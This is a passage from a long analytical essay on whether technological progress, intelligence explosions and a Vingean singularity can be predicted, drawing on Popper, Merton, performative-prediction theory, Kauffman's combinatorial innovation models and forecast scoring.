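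The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated but show, according to Smith, that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude from an economic model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. However, a company whose researchers are AI systems it can copy may be able to increase research effort faster than the difficulty rises.

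On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Patel thinks AI improves this fast in any field where computers can check answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice, including AI research. He also thinks much of AI research is persistent work and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, which models already do well.

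The comparison works well for writing faster code or fixing a training program, where a computer can check the result in minutes, but less well for the ideas that matter most. A proof is right or wrong whatever its size, but a company may need months of computing to learn whether a new method works in its largest model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also accepts the sceptics' point that current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which makes them less productive than their test scores suggest. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

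The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks the argument is an old one. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. He republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He says the review had already sketched the analysis economists now need, and he directs readers in a hurry to the part about Moore's law and the demand for computing.

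The effect of a cheaper product on the economy depends on how much people spend on it. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much, their spending stays the same, and the next halving matters as much as the last. If they buy less than twice as much, computing becomes a smaller part of the economy, and each further improvement adds less to growth. If they buy more than twice as much, the effect grows. Companies are spending much more on computing as it gets cheaper, so for now demand favours acceleration. That could change if AI runs out of work that people will pay for, or if weak links elsewhere leave it nothing useful to speed up.

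Smith doubts that the dispute matters as much as its participants think. In his preface to Naam's essay he calls himself agnostic about a runaway, but says that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way. By November he had come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should be organised around an intelligence explosion. He has a point about the size of the change, because a loop that made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating would not be a runaway, but people would still have to deal with ten years of discoveries every year.

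## Whether a future made by greater minds can be imagined

If machines made ten years of discoveries every year, people would fall behind, but they could catch up later if they were able to learn what the machines had found. Vinge's claim about foresight is more radical in its strong form, which holds that minds greater than ours will act for reasons we could not grasp even with unlimited time, so nobody today can imagine the world they will make. If so, slowing the feedback loop would give people more time but would not help them understand those reasons.

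### The opaque wall

The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he once tried a similar story. The reply from the magazine editor John Campbell began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI.

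By 1993 Vinge thought that more and more science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They used to place godlike beings millions of years ahead. Now, when they extended technological trends as carefully as they could, they soon reached a point beyond which they had nothing to say. Even an empire covering several planets seemed to lie beyond that point.

An author who writes down what a cleverer character decides must first work out the decision, and an author who can do that is as clever as the character. If minds cleverer than ours are about to run the world, nobody can write its history in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making them. The principle fails only where perfect play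 is already known, as in noughts and crosses.

A reader of that article objects, correctly, that people could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one a second would need more than a thousand years to find a move that took the machine three minutes. Novelists do the same thing on a smaller scale when they spend a week on a remark that their detective makes at once. So an author with enough time can portray a character who merely thinks faster.

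### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster. To show that even such a mind would be hard to control, he imagined being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every second that passed outside, the prisoner would have more than eleven days to plan an escape.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a mind that is better than a human's, not just faster. As an example, he imagined a dog's mind sped up greatly, and doubted that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it human insight. He thought that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might produce something different.

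A fast human mind would surprise everyone else, but it could write a textbook about what it had done, and other people could spend years studying it. The strong form of Vinge's claim therefore requires a mind that is better, not just faster, and a gap between that mind and ours like the one between people and dogs.

Whether people can imagine a future made by greater minds was a central question in a debate that Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

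Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly. People gained that ability when they acquired language, which can express almost anything, so he thought they should be able to learn the general nature of much greater minds. Damien Sullivan, another participant, compared people to an old computer with very little memory. A modern computer is far more powerful, but it is still the same kind of machine, unlike a wristwatch. He saw no reason to think that greater minds would differ from ours in kind, though he accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold.

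That exception could cover a great deal. A mathematician could follow the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis one step at a time, but nobody could hold all 60,000 pages in mind. Hanson answered that groups understand things that none of their members do. Yet a thousand mathematicians who had each read sixty pages might establish that the proof is right without any of them knowing why it works.

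Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He had also come to take more seriously a milder possibility, that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a person's but draw on vastly better unconscious processes. Such a creature would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge called "fairly imaginable".

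Vinge could describe even some of the stranger features of greater minds in clear, ordinary English, though nobody knows what being such a mind would feel like. He suggested that they would copy and merge pieces of themselves and share thoughts much faster than speech allows. In a 1996 essay he compared them to bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, and to companies, which merge, split up and leave their knowledge to others when they fail.

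### A question for someone in 1500

In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, the philosopher Max More quotes a comparison Vinge liked to use. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected the singularity to leave us in the goldfish's position.

But Twain could not have predicted 1997, so the comparison is about understanding the future once it arrives. A forecaster can fail in more ordinary ways, by getting the details wrong, missing the broad outcome, or lacking the concepts needed to describe it. Suppose someone had asked a well-read Venetian merchant in 1500 what the world would be like now.

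He could not have predicted details such as who would govern France or what a phone would look like. But people cannot predict such details even fifty years ahead, so this failure is not evidence that a future made by greater minds is unimaginable.

A Venetian of Leonardo da Vinci's time might have predicted some broad features of today's world fairly well. People still trade, borrow money, fall ill and fight wars, and he could have guessed that books would get cheaper because printing had already lowered their price. He would probably have expected, wrongly, that most people everywhere would still farm and that many of their children would die young, but he would have understood the right answers if told them. Even the news that people cross the Atlantic by air in a few hours would have made sense to him, though it would have astonished him, because Leonardo was already drawing flying machines.

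Concepts would have given him the most trouble. "She writes software that searches genomes for mutations" contains no noun he would have understood in our sense. *Strong uncontainability*, on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives a similar example. Someone in the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth would cool their houses might suggest building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They would not recognize even an exact blueprint of an air conditioner as an answer, because the machine depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody knew then.

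But our merchant could have learned that relation. He knew about pumps and bellows, so a few lessons would have taught him most of it. Babies in 1500 had much the same brains as babies today, so one of them could have grown up to write software with the right teaching. The merchant fails to predict the present in all three ways, but unlike a goldfish, he could have learned to understand it.

This test is biased towards finding that people can understand, because people invented nearly all the concepts in it and can learn what other people have invented. Concepts that a machine discovers are better evidence. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's choices seem to have learned something from them, which counts against the strong claim, at least in chess. But the researchers had kept only simple, teachable concepts, so they could easily have filtered out any that people can't understand.

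### Knowing the result but not the moves

Some predictions about a greater mind don't require understanding how it thinks. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. He still predicts confidently that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn and still be sure of arriving. The visitor only has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

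*Vingean uncertainty* shows how odd this knowledge is. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue and estimate the probability of each move it might make. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts for the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If your estimates leave a 5 per cent chance of a blunder on every move, RandomBlue has only about a 13 per cent chance of playing forty moves without one. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that you missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

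Our merchant could have reasoned this way about houses. If he had assumed that people would keep wanting cool rooms and would become much better at getting what they want, he could have predicted cool rooms without any idea of an air conditioner. Somebody today could likewise predict that greater minds who wanted to cure a disease would cure it, if a cure is possible.

Predicting an outcome from a mind's goal and skill fails when the goal is unknown. Chess players must try to win, but no rule sets the goals of a mind in the world at large. If a friend driving a visitor to the airport has secretly decided to go to the coast instead, greater skill only makes it more certain that the visitor will miss the flight. Even when the goal is known, many different outcomes can satisfy it. A win for Kasparov could end in any of a vast number of positions, and there might be as many ways to cure a disease,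 some with side effects that matter more than the cure.

People may recognise a greater mind's means without knowing its goal. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, people find an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. This gives some reason to expect greater minds to collect energy and materials, but we still would not know how they would use them.

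Physics also rules some things out. Vinge had suggested that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and measure would be attainable. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 debate, pointed out that greater minds probably still could not send signals faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge accepted that these were good examples of clear goals that nobody could reach.

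Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, thought that people might be able to predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that affect them without understanding the thoughts behind them. Writers often said that we would understand posthumans no better than insects understand us, and Finney replied that insects do rather well. A butterfly knows nothing about human thought, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which is most of what it needs to know about them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around us.

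This is a good answer to the claim that we can know nothing, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Insects cope with people mainly because those that coped badly died out over many generations. A butterfly that avoids every human hand can still lose all its young when a farmer sprays the field where they feed, which is an event it cannot imagine.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who also commented in 1998, proposed first finding out what the greater minds would want. He argued that because people will create these minds or become them, the future would probably follow the values of the most influential people at the time. This makes the large assumption that nobody makes a serious mistake in passing those values on. He also accepted that someone could know the values and still be unable to work out what world would best satisfy them. The loop between tools and minds makes prediction harder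 still, because new abilities change what people want. For example, few people who cannot read want a library. If amplification gives people new desires as well as new powers, their present values are a poor guide to the future they will make.

### Whether the claim can be tested

Hanson had asked specifically about Vinge's idea because discussions of "the singularity" kept drifting to other topics. By the end he complained that there was too little to examine, since Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right but largely agreed that the idea was vague. In a message that Hanson (1998) quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that people could debate Vinge's view only after adding a specific model and assumptions they could challenge.

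Vinge's replies made the claim easier to defend but less striking. He now said that later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, and called this mild form "still very credible". Hanson found it hard to object to, writing that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of further progress. Vinge's suggestion that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines remained controversial, and he supported it mainly with an analogy. Human thought can try out ideas far faster than natural selection can, and he expected machines to bring a similar jump in speed.

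The strong claim could be tested now that machines produce results people have not absorbed. If students in ten years can learn the main ideas of the Riemann proof from a textbook, people can understand at least one product of a machine that outdid every mathematician. If nobody can explain the proof even with AI's help, that would be weaker evidence in Vinge's favour, because the proof might contain no illuminating idea.

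Which form people believe matters in practice. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good one, since they cannot tell what their actions will lead to. Hanson said that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking further, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to try. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, compared his own thoughts about software after the singularity to a tadpole's thoughts about managing wetlands. But he also advised his audience to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each, which would be pointless if the future were completely unknowable.

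### A wall or a horizon

Michael Lorrey, another participant in 1998, argued that the singularity is a horizon that moves as people approach it, so nobody will ever reach it. As people's intelligence grows, he wrote, so does their ability to imagine what comes next, and they go on thinking of themselves as ordinary humans. History offers some support for this. About twenty generations separate us from the Venetian merchant, and each found the tools it grew up with normal. The merchant could not have imagined our world, but there was no year in which his descendants suddenly became unable to imagine what came next.

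If minds change with their tools, people living close to the supposed date of the singularity might notice nothing special. Vinge recalled that someone in his audience at a 1982 AI conference said a gradual singularity, in which people and machines together form one greater being, had happened centuries ago.

Whether people can keep seeing as far into the future depends on whether their foresight improves as fast as change accelerates. Suppose a forecaster can see twenty years ahead at today's pace. If change becomes ten times faster and the forecaster doesn't improve, the twenty years shrink to two. If better tools also let the forecaster anticipate ten times as much change, the range stays at twenty years. Foresight seems to have kept up reasonably well on some subjects in the past, but that isn't guaranteed to continue.

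Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because he doubted that someone who went through it would still be the same person. A child includes everything the embryo was, but it would be strange to say the embryo had kept up with events. In 1993 he had asked how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with its earlier self. If the answer is very little, the fact that our successors will find their world ordinary does not help us imagine it.

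A horizon that recedes as people learn also doesn't help those who stop learning. Lorrey himself expected anyone too many generations of software behind to become culturally obsolete. Sullivan thought that a broad-minded person could follow almost anything, but gave the example of isolated hunter-gatherers who are overwhelmed by meeting an industrial society that finds the encounter ordinary. If machines make most of the advances and people don't learn from them, everybody could be in the hunter-gatherers' position.

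The twenty generations since 1500 also met new concepts as children, when learning is easiest, and had decades to get used to them. If the next five centuries' worth of change took ten years, a child who started school at the beginning would still be in school at the end.

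## Why the growth of knowledge is hard to predict

People may be unable to predict the growth of knowledge even if nobody ever becomes cleverer, because they cannot know a discovery before they make it, forecasts change what people do, and each invention makes new inventions possible. A Venetian merchant centuries ago could not have predicted software, although the people who eventually invented it had brains much like his.

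### Popper's proof

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against the view that scientific laws let people predict the course of history. He had Marxism mainly in mind. In a preface from 1957, he admitted that the book's own arguments showed only that historicism, as he called this view, was a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives his outline of the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

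1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Knowledge influences history, but it also has causes. Governments at war pay for weapons research, for example, and rich countries with ageing populations pay for research on dementia. Someone who could predict what societies will want might therefore predict roughly where knowledge will grow.

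Popper's reason for the second premise is that anyone who could predict a future discovery in full would already have made it. He applied this to scientists, or calculating machines, trying to predict their own future results. The restriction to their own results matters, because a teacher can predict quite well what a pupil will learn next year. The argument still applies to humanity as a whole, which has no teacher who already knows what it will discover.

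Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has made his premise true by definition. It compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's logic can't show that people will ever discover anything new. This is a fair objection to calling his argument "logical", but it hardly helps a forecaster, since new discoveries are almost certain.

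A more serious objection is that people can know that they will learn something, and even when, without knowing what they will learn. A programmer who starts a three-day calculation on Monday knows that the answer will arrive on Thursday. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build one. The second premise therefore holds only for the contents of a discovery, not for its date or the kind of device it makes possible.

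Popper's conclusion is then much weaker. Mises Wire points out that somebody might know that capitalism is doomed even if nobody can predict every important development. Popper could answer that an unforeseen discovery might save capitalism. A partial forecast is safe only if no discovery could overturn it. Somebody in 1960 might have correctly predicted the growth of telephone traffic but badly overestimated how much copper wire it would need, because engineers later learned to send calls through glass fibre.

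Popper's argument doesn't show that extrapolating technological progress must fail, though it can. Moore's law held fairly steadily from 1971 to 2014, even though the chips of 2014 depended on ideas that nobody had in 1971. Some critics of AI forecasts claim more than Popper's argument supports. For example, *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims Popper proved that nobody can extrapolate the creation of knowledge from current trends, and uses this against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

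### The wheel and the chain reaction

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb illustrates Popper's point with a Stone Age tribe whose chief planner wants a report on the future. The report will miss nearly everything important unless it predicts the wheel, but anyone who can predict the wheel already knows what it looks like and how to build it.

The example oversimplifies slightly, because someone can know what a device looks like without being able to make it. A cart wheel must be round and strong and turn on its axle without jamming, and Leonardo drew flying machines that nobody could have flown. The forecaster could also have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads, just as the merchant could have predicted cool rooms, but that prediction would not have led anyone to expect potter's wheels, water mills or clocks.

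The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi applied similar reasoning to AI in a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She considered only scenarios in which AI becomes smarter than people, not misuse or accidents. She said that the case for smarter-than-human AI by 2030 rests on recursive self-improvement, but that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build something smarter than us, because anyone who knew would have built it already. She concluded that the prediction is "purely speculative" and gives no rational basis for concern.

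The mathematician Olle Häggström, who also works at the institute, admires Taleb's passage but thinks it calls only for humility. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) objected that Hattiangadi's argument would apply equally to every future technology, because the only fact about AI it uses is that the technology doesn't exist yet. If the argument were sound, economists' growth forecasts would also lack a rational basis, because they assume that people will keep inventing things.

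Häggström's best example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter about nuclear weapons that nobody yet knew how to build. Häggström says that if Hattiangadi's argument were sound, Rutherford would have been right to dismiss atomic power and the letter would have had no rational basis.

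He adds that people who refuse to think about unbuilt technologies are left with trial and error. That has mostly served humanity well, because when an inventor dies in a crash, others learn from it and improve the design. But trial and error would not work for a machine whose first serious failure killed everyone.

These replies defeat the argument as Hattiangadi put it in the clip, but someone who accepts Häggström's reply can still make a milder argument, that confidence in a date such as 2030 should depend on how much people know about how self-improvement would work. In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. By August 1939 chemists had split uranium, and physicists had found that each split releases neutrons that could cause more splits. Because scientists understood more of the mechanism, the letter was much better supported than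 a similar warning in 1933 would have been. But knowing little about how self-improvement would work is also a poor reason to be confident that it won't happen. Rutherford made that mistake about nuclear energy.

Hattiangadi's demand for the exact operations is also too strict for AI. The people who built AlphaZero couldn't have listed the chess concepts it would learn, some of which were new to grandmasters. So people can build a machine that outplays them without knowing in advance what will make it good. A machine might build a better successor in the same way, though this doesn't show that it would succeed.

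### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Moore's law is a less impressive forecast than it looks, because people worked to make it true. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1996. Everyone in the industry knew that a company that did not keep roughly to the curve would fall behind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which quotes him, argues that forecasts about AI have similar effects. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down.

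The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) for a false belief that becomes true because it changes how people behave. In his parable, the Last National Bank is financially sound in 1932 until depositors hear a rumour that it cannot pay its debts. They queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Those who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

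A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". If a government warns of a shortage of engineers, so many students may choose engineering that the shortage never comes. Astronomers don't have this problem, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that Popper called the influence of predictions on events the "Oedipus effect".

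There is an argument that no public forecast can be correct. Once people hear a forecast, it affects what they do. The forecaster can revise it to allow for their reaction, but they will then react to the revision, and so on. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the argument to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who concluded that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

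In 1954 two papers showed that the revisions need not go on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied markets, while the social scientist Herbert Simon studied election polls. Suppose that a new kind of battery looks promising and that laboratories must decide whether to work on it. Most would rather avoid a crowded race. If nobody publishes a forecast, 70 per cent will join. If somebody announces that p per cent will join and everyone believes it, the share that actually joins is

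R(p) = 90 − 0.5p

A forecast that 70 per cent of laboratories will join puts many of them off, and only 55 per cent join. If the forecaster had announced 55 per cent, 62.5 per cent would have joined, and if the forecaster had announced 62.5 per cent, 58.75 per cent would have joined. Each correction brings the forecast closer to 60 per cent. If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, 60 per cent join, so the forecast is correct even though announcing it changed the outcome from 70 per cent.

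Simon's argument, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains with a drawing, shows that a correct forecast exists for any formula in which the outcome changes continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes. Let the forecast p run from 0 to 100 per cent, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows. When the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and when it is 100, the outcome cannot be higher. R(p) − p therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because it changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast is correct at that point. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to any number of dimensions.

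If reactions to a forecast jump at some point, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that 45 per cent of laboratories join after any forecast of 60 per cent or more, and 75 per cent join after any lower one. Every forecast of 60 per cent or more is then too high, and every other forecast is too low. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think continuous reactions are unrealistic and that the result therefore rarely applies. The objection seems weak for a large crowd, because people change their minds at different points and their jumps average out. It is stronger where a few governments or AI companies make the decisions that matter, since a single decision can then change the outcome greatly.

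*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends the analysis to economies in which people are uncertain about what will happen. In such an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In other cases, several different forecasts could each prove correct. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. The battery laboratories are mostly hermits. Engineers choosing a technical standard are trackers, because each wants to use what the others use. Suppose that when engineers believe a forecast that a share p of them will adopt a new standard, the share who actually adopt it is 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts that none,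 half or all of them will adopt it would then each be correct if believed. A forecaster with enough influence could make any of the three come true, so a correct forecast would be very little evidence of foresight.

Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing R, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the battery example, if half of the laboratories ignore the announcement, the correct forecast is 64 per cent instead of 60. Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never learn enough to work out the correct forecast, even if there is one.

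A forecaster can learn R from experience if similar situations keep recurring, as they do with elections. A new tool has no such record. In 1960 nobody had seen how people would respond to cheap computing, and the response changed as computers gave them new things to do and to want. Von Foerster's formula failed because people did not respond to better technology as they had before, even though they were responding to familiar things such as food, income and education. Someone forecasting a singularity has no comparable cases to learn from.

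Grunberg and Modigliani thought that their result left social scientists mainly with the ordinary difficulty of making a correct forecast in private. But secrecy does not solve Popper's problem for inventions, because the forecaster would still have to predict what people will do with an invention that nobody has thought of.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks forecasters often cannot even list the possibilities. Physicists usually begin with a configuration space, a fixed set of all the states a system could be in, and then calculate how the system moves among them. *Biocosmology* (2022) explains that Kauffman proposed an alternative for living systems, the "adjacent possible", which consists of the things that could come next, given what exists now.

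People make new things by modifying or combining old ones. Nobody could combine gliders and internal combustion engines into a powered aeroplane until both existed. Each invention also changes what can follow, as the aeroplane did by making airports and aerial photography possible. Kauffman also holds that nobody can list in advance everything that could follow, because nobody can list all the uses of even one object. A screwdriver can turn screws, open paint tins and prop doors open, and someone may later find a use for it that depends on an object nobody has made yet.

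Kauffman's claim is most convincing when it is about uses. A critic could object that a list of all possible arrangements of atoms would include every future machine, but nobody could finish the list, and it would not show which arrangements people would find useful or for what.

He and his colleagues also wrote an equation for how the number of things grows. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, call the number of types of goods M and let it grow as follows:

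M(t+1) = M(t) + α₁·C(M,1) + α₂·C(M,2) + α₃·C(M,3) + …

C(M,2) is the number of possible pairs of M goods, C(M,3) is the number of possible sets of three, and so on. The α's are the chances that a single good, a pair or a larger set will lead to a useful new good in one period. These chances get smaller as sets get larger, because combining many things is harder.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, added chance and allowed old goods to disappear. In their main example there are ten goods, none ever disappears, and in each period a single good has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one. For a pair the chance is 1 in 10,000, for a set of three 1 in a million, and so on. Their formulas give these results:

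| Goods | New goods per period | Average wait until the number is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 242 periods |
| 50 | 0.64 | 95 periods |
| 100 | 1.7 | 47 periods |
| 500 | 144 | 0.7 periods |

Progress is slow at first because nearly all new goods come from modifying a single old one. Ten goods form only 45 pairs, which almost never lead to anything. But 500 goods form about 125,000 pairs and 21 million sets of three, so combinations supply more than 96 per cent of the new goods, even though the rules haven't changed. On average, going from 10 goods to 100 takes about 195 periods, while going from 100 to infinity takes only 47.

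If goods can disappear, their number may never grow rapidly. Steel's team ran ten simulations in which each good had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in each period. The number of goods exploded in seven of them and fell to zero in three. With ten goods, people gain about 0.105 goods per period on average and lose 0.1, so the outcome depends largely on chance. Once there were about 100 goods, the number soon exploded.

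### Predicting a rise without knowing what rises

The equation predicts how many inventions there will be. It does this by counting combinations without describing them, so it is compatible with the idea behind it, Kauffman's claim that nobody can list future inventions. Similarly, an insurance company can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

Insurers can do this because they have records of many deaths and death rates change slowly. Forecasters using the equation would need similarly good estimates of the chances that combinations succeed. In the example with ten goods, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would put the average date of the explosion at period 242, with a standard deviation of about 28. If single goods succeeded twice as often, pairs four times as often and so on, the average date would be about period 89. People would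 then typically invent about five new goods in the first twenty periods instead of two, so an observer who counted three could not tell which case was the real one.

*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) shows that in other versions of the equation the curve gives even less warning. In one, each good has a 1 per cent chance per step of leading to a modified version, while each combination has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The number of goods grows exponentially at almost exactly 1 per cent per step for about two hundred steps, then explodes when there are only around 17 goods. Until then, the curve looks the same as it would if combinations never succeeded. The team concludes that the timing of the explosion is essentially impossible to predict until the explosion is under way.

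The date may also depend heavily on the initial number of goods, M. Bellina and colleagues give a formula for a version in which every combination has the same chance and time is continuous. The wait in that formula is proportional to 1/2^M, so undercounting by one good doubles the predicted wait, and undercounting by ten makes it about a thousand times too long. In the example from Steel's team, however, starting with eleven goods instead of ten shortens the wait by only 4 per cent. The choice of version therefore matters as much as an accurate count, and the history of real tools gives little evidence about which to choose.

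Koppl's team combined the equation with a standard model of production and adjusted it to match world output from the year 1 to 2015. The fitted model shows a long period of little growth and then a sudden rise. They argue that the industrial revolution needed no special cause, such as England's institutions or religion, because people who kept tinkering were bound to reach a takeoff eventually.

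The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The model has nine parameters, and the team took population figures from historical records instead of having the model produce them. Since more people produce more output, some of the sudden rise comes from those figures. The calibrated model also starts with 50 or 88 types of goods in the year 1, but Steel and colleagues suggest that people already had thousands of kinds of tools 5,000 years ago, so the M in the equation cannot be a simple count of real goods. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that they are attempting the easier task of explaining the past, not the harder one of predicting the future.

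A larger problem is that the equation ignores the need for people to try a combination before they can discover that it works. It gives each combination a fixed chance of success per period, however many combinations there are. If every combination succeeded, two goods would become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10^38. Eight billion people each testing one combination per second for a century would get through about 2.5 × 10^19 of the combinations of 127 goods, or about one in seven billion billion.

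If people can test only a thousand combinations a year and one in a thousand works, they get one new good a year, so the number of goods rises in a straight line however many combinations are possible. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a limit to the equation to account for the number of inventors, but leave this for later work. Machines that test ideas could raise this limit a great deal, but the equation does not determine by how much. Growth in the number of possible combinations therefore does not show that inventions will grow as fast.

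### Contents, dates and totals

The limits on prediction look different in a practical case, such as forecasting which new drugs doctors will use, when they will have a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and how many new drugs regulators will approve each year.

Popper's argument implies that nobody can fully describe drugs that depend on undiscovered biology. But forecasters can name some of the drugs that doctors will use in five years, because companies are already testing them. They can see that far ahead only because testing is slow. If companies could go from an idea to an approved drug in a month, forecasters could name new drugs only about a month ahead.

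Someone could in principle forecast the date of a cure, and neither Popper nor Taleb shows otherwise. But a confident forecast could attract enough money to bring the cure forward, or lead other funders to think they aren't needed. To allow for this, the forecaster must know how funders will react. According to work on the adjacent possible, a steady record of progress also may not show when a rapid rise will begin, even if one is coming.

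Totals, such as the number of new drugs approved each year, are the easiest to predict, because an unexpected drug in one area can make up for a missing one in another. American regulators have recently approved roughly fifty new drugs a year, so a forecast of about fifty for next year would probably be close. But no one could infer from that forecast whether the drugs would include a cure for Alzheimer's. The forecast could also be badly wrong if researchers found a much faster way to invent or test drugs, which is the kind of change that people who expect a singularity are predicting.

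## How past forecasts of technology have fared

People have published thousands of technology forecasts that include dates, and many of those dates have passed. Comparing these forecasts with what happened shows how large the errors usually are, which cannot be worked out from arguments about the limits of prediction.

### Scoring a forecast

People can score a forecast if it names an event, a date and a probability. A vague forecast such as "AI may transform medicine in the coming years" can hardly turn out to be wrong, so people can learn little from it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Lu (2025), in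 *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used the Brier score to compare language models with people on 464 questions. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a given kind of forecast stays better than a guess.

Easy questions also produce low scores. If one event in fifty on a list happens, someone who gives every event a zero probability will average 0.02 without knowing anything about them. It is therefore better to compare forecasters with each other on the same questions, or with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

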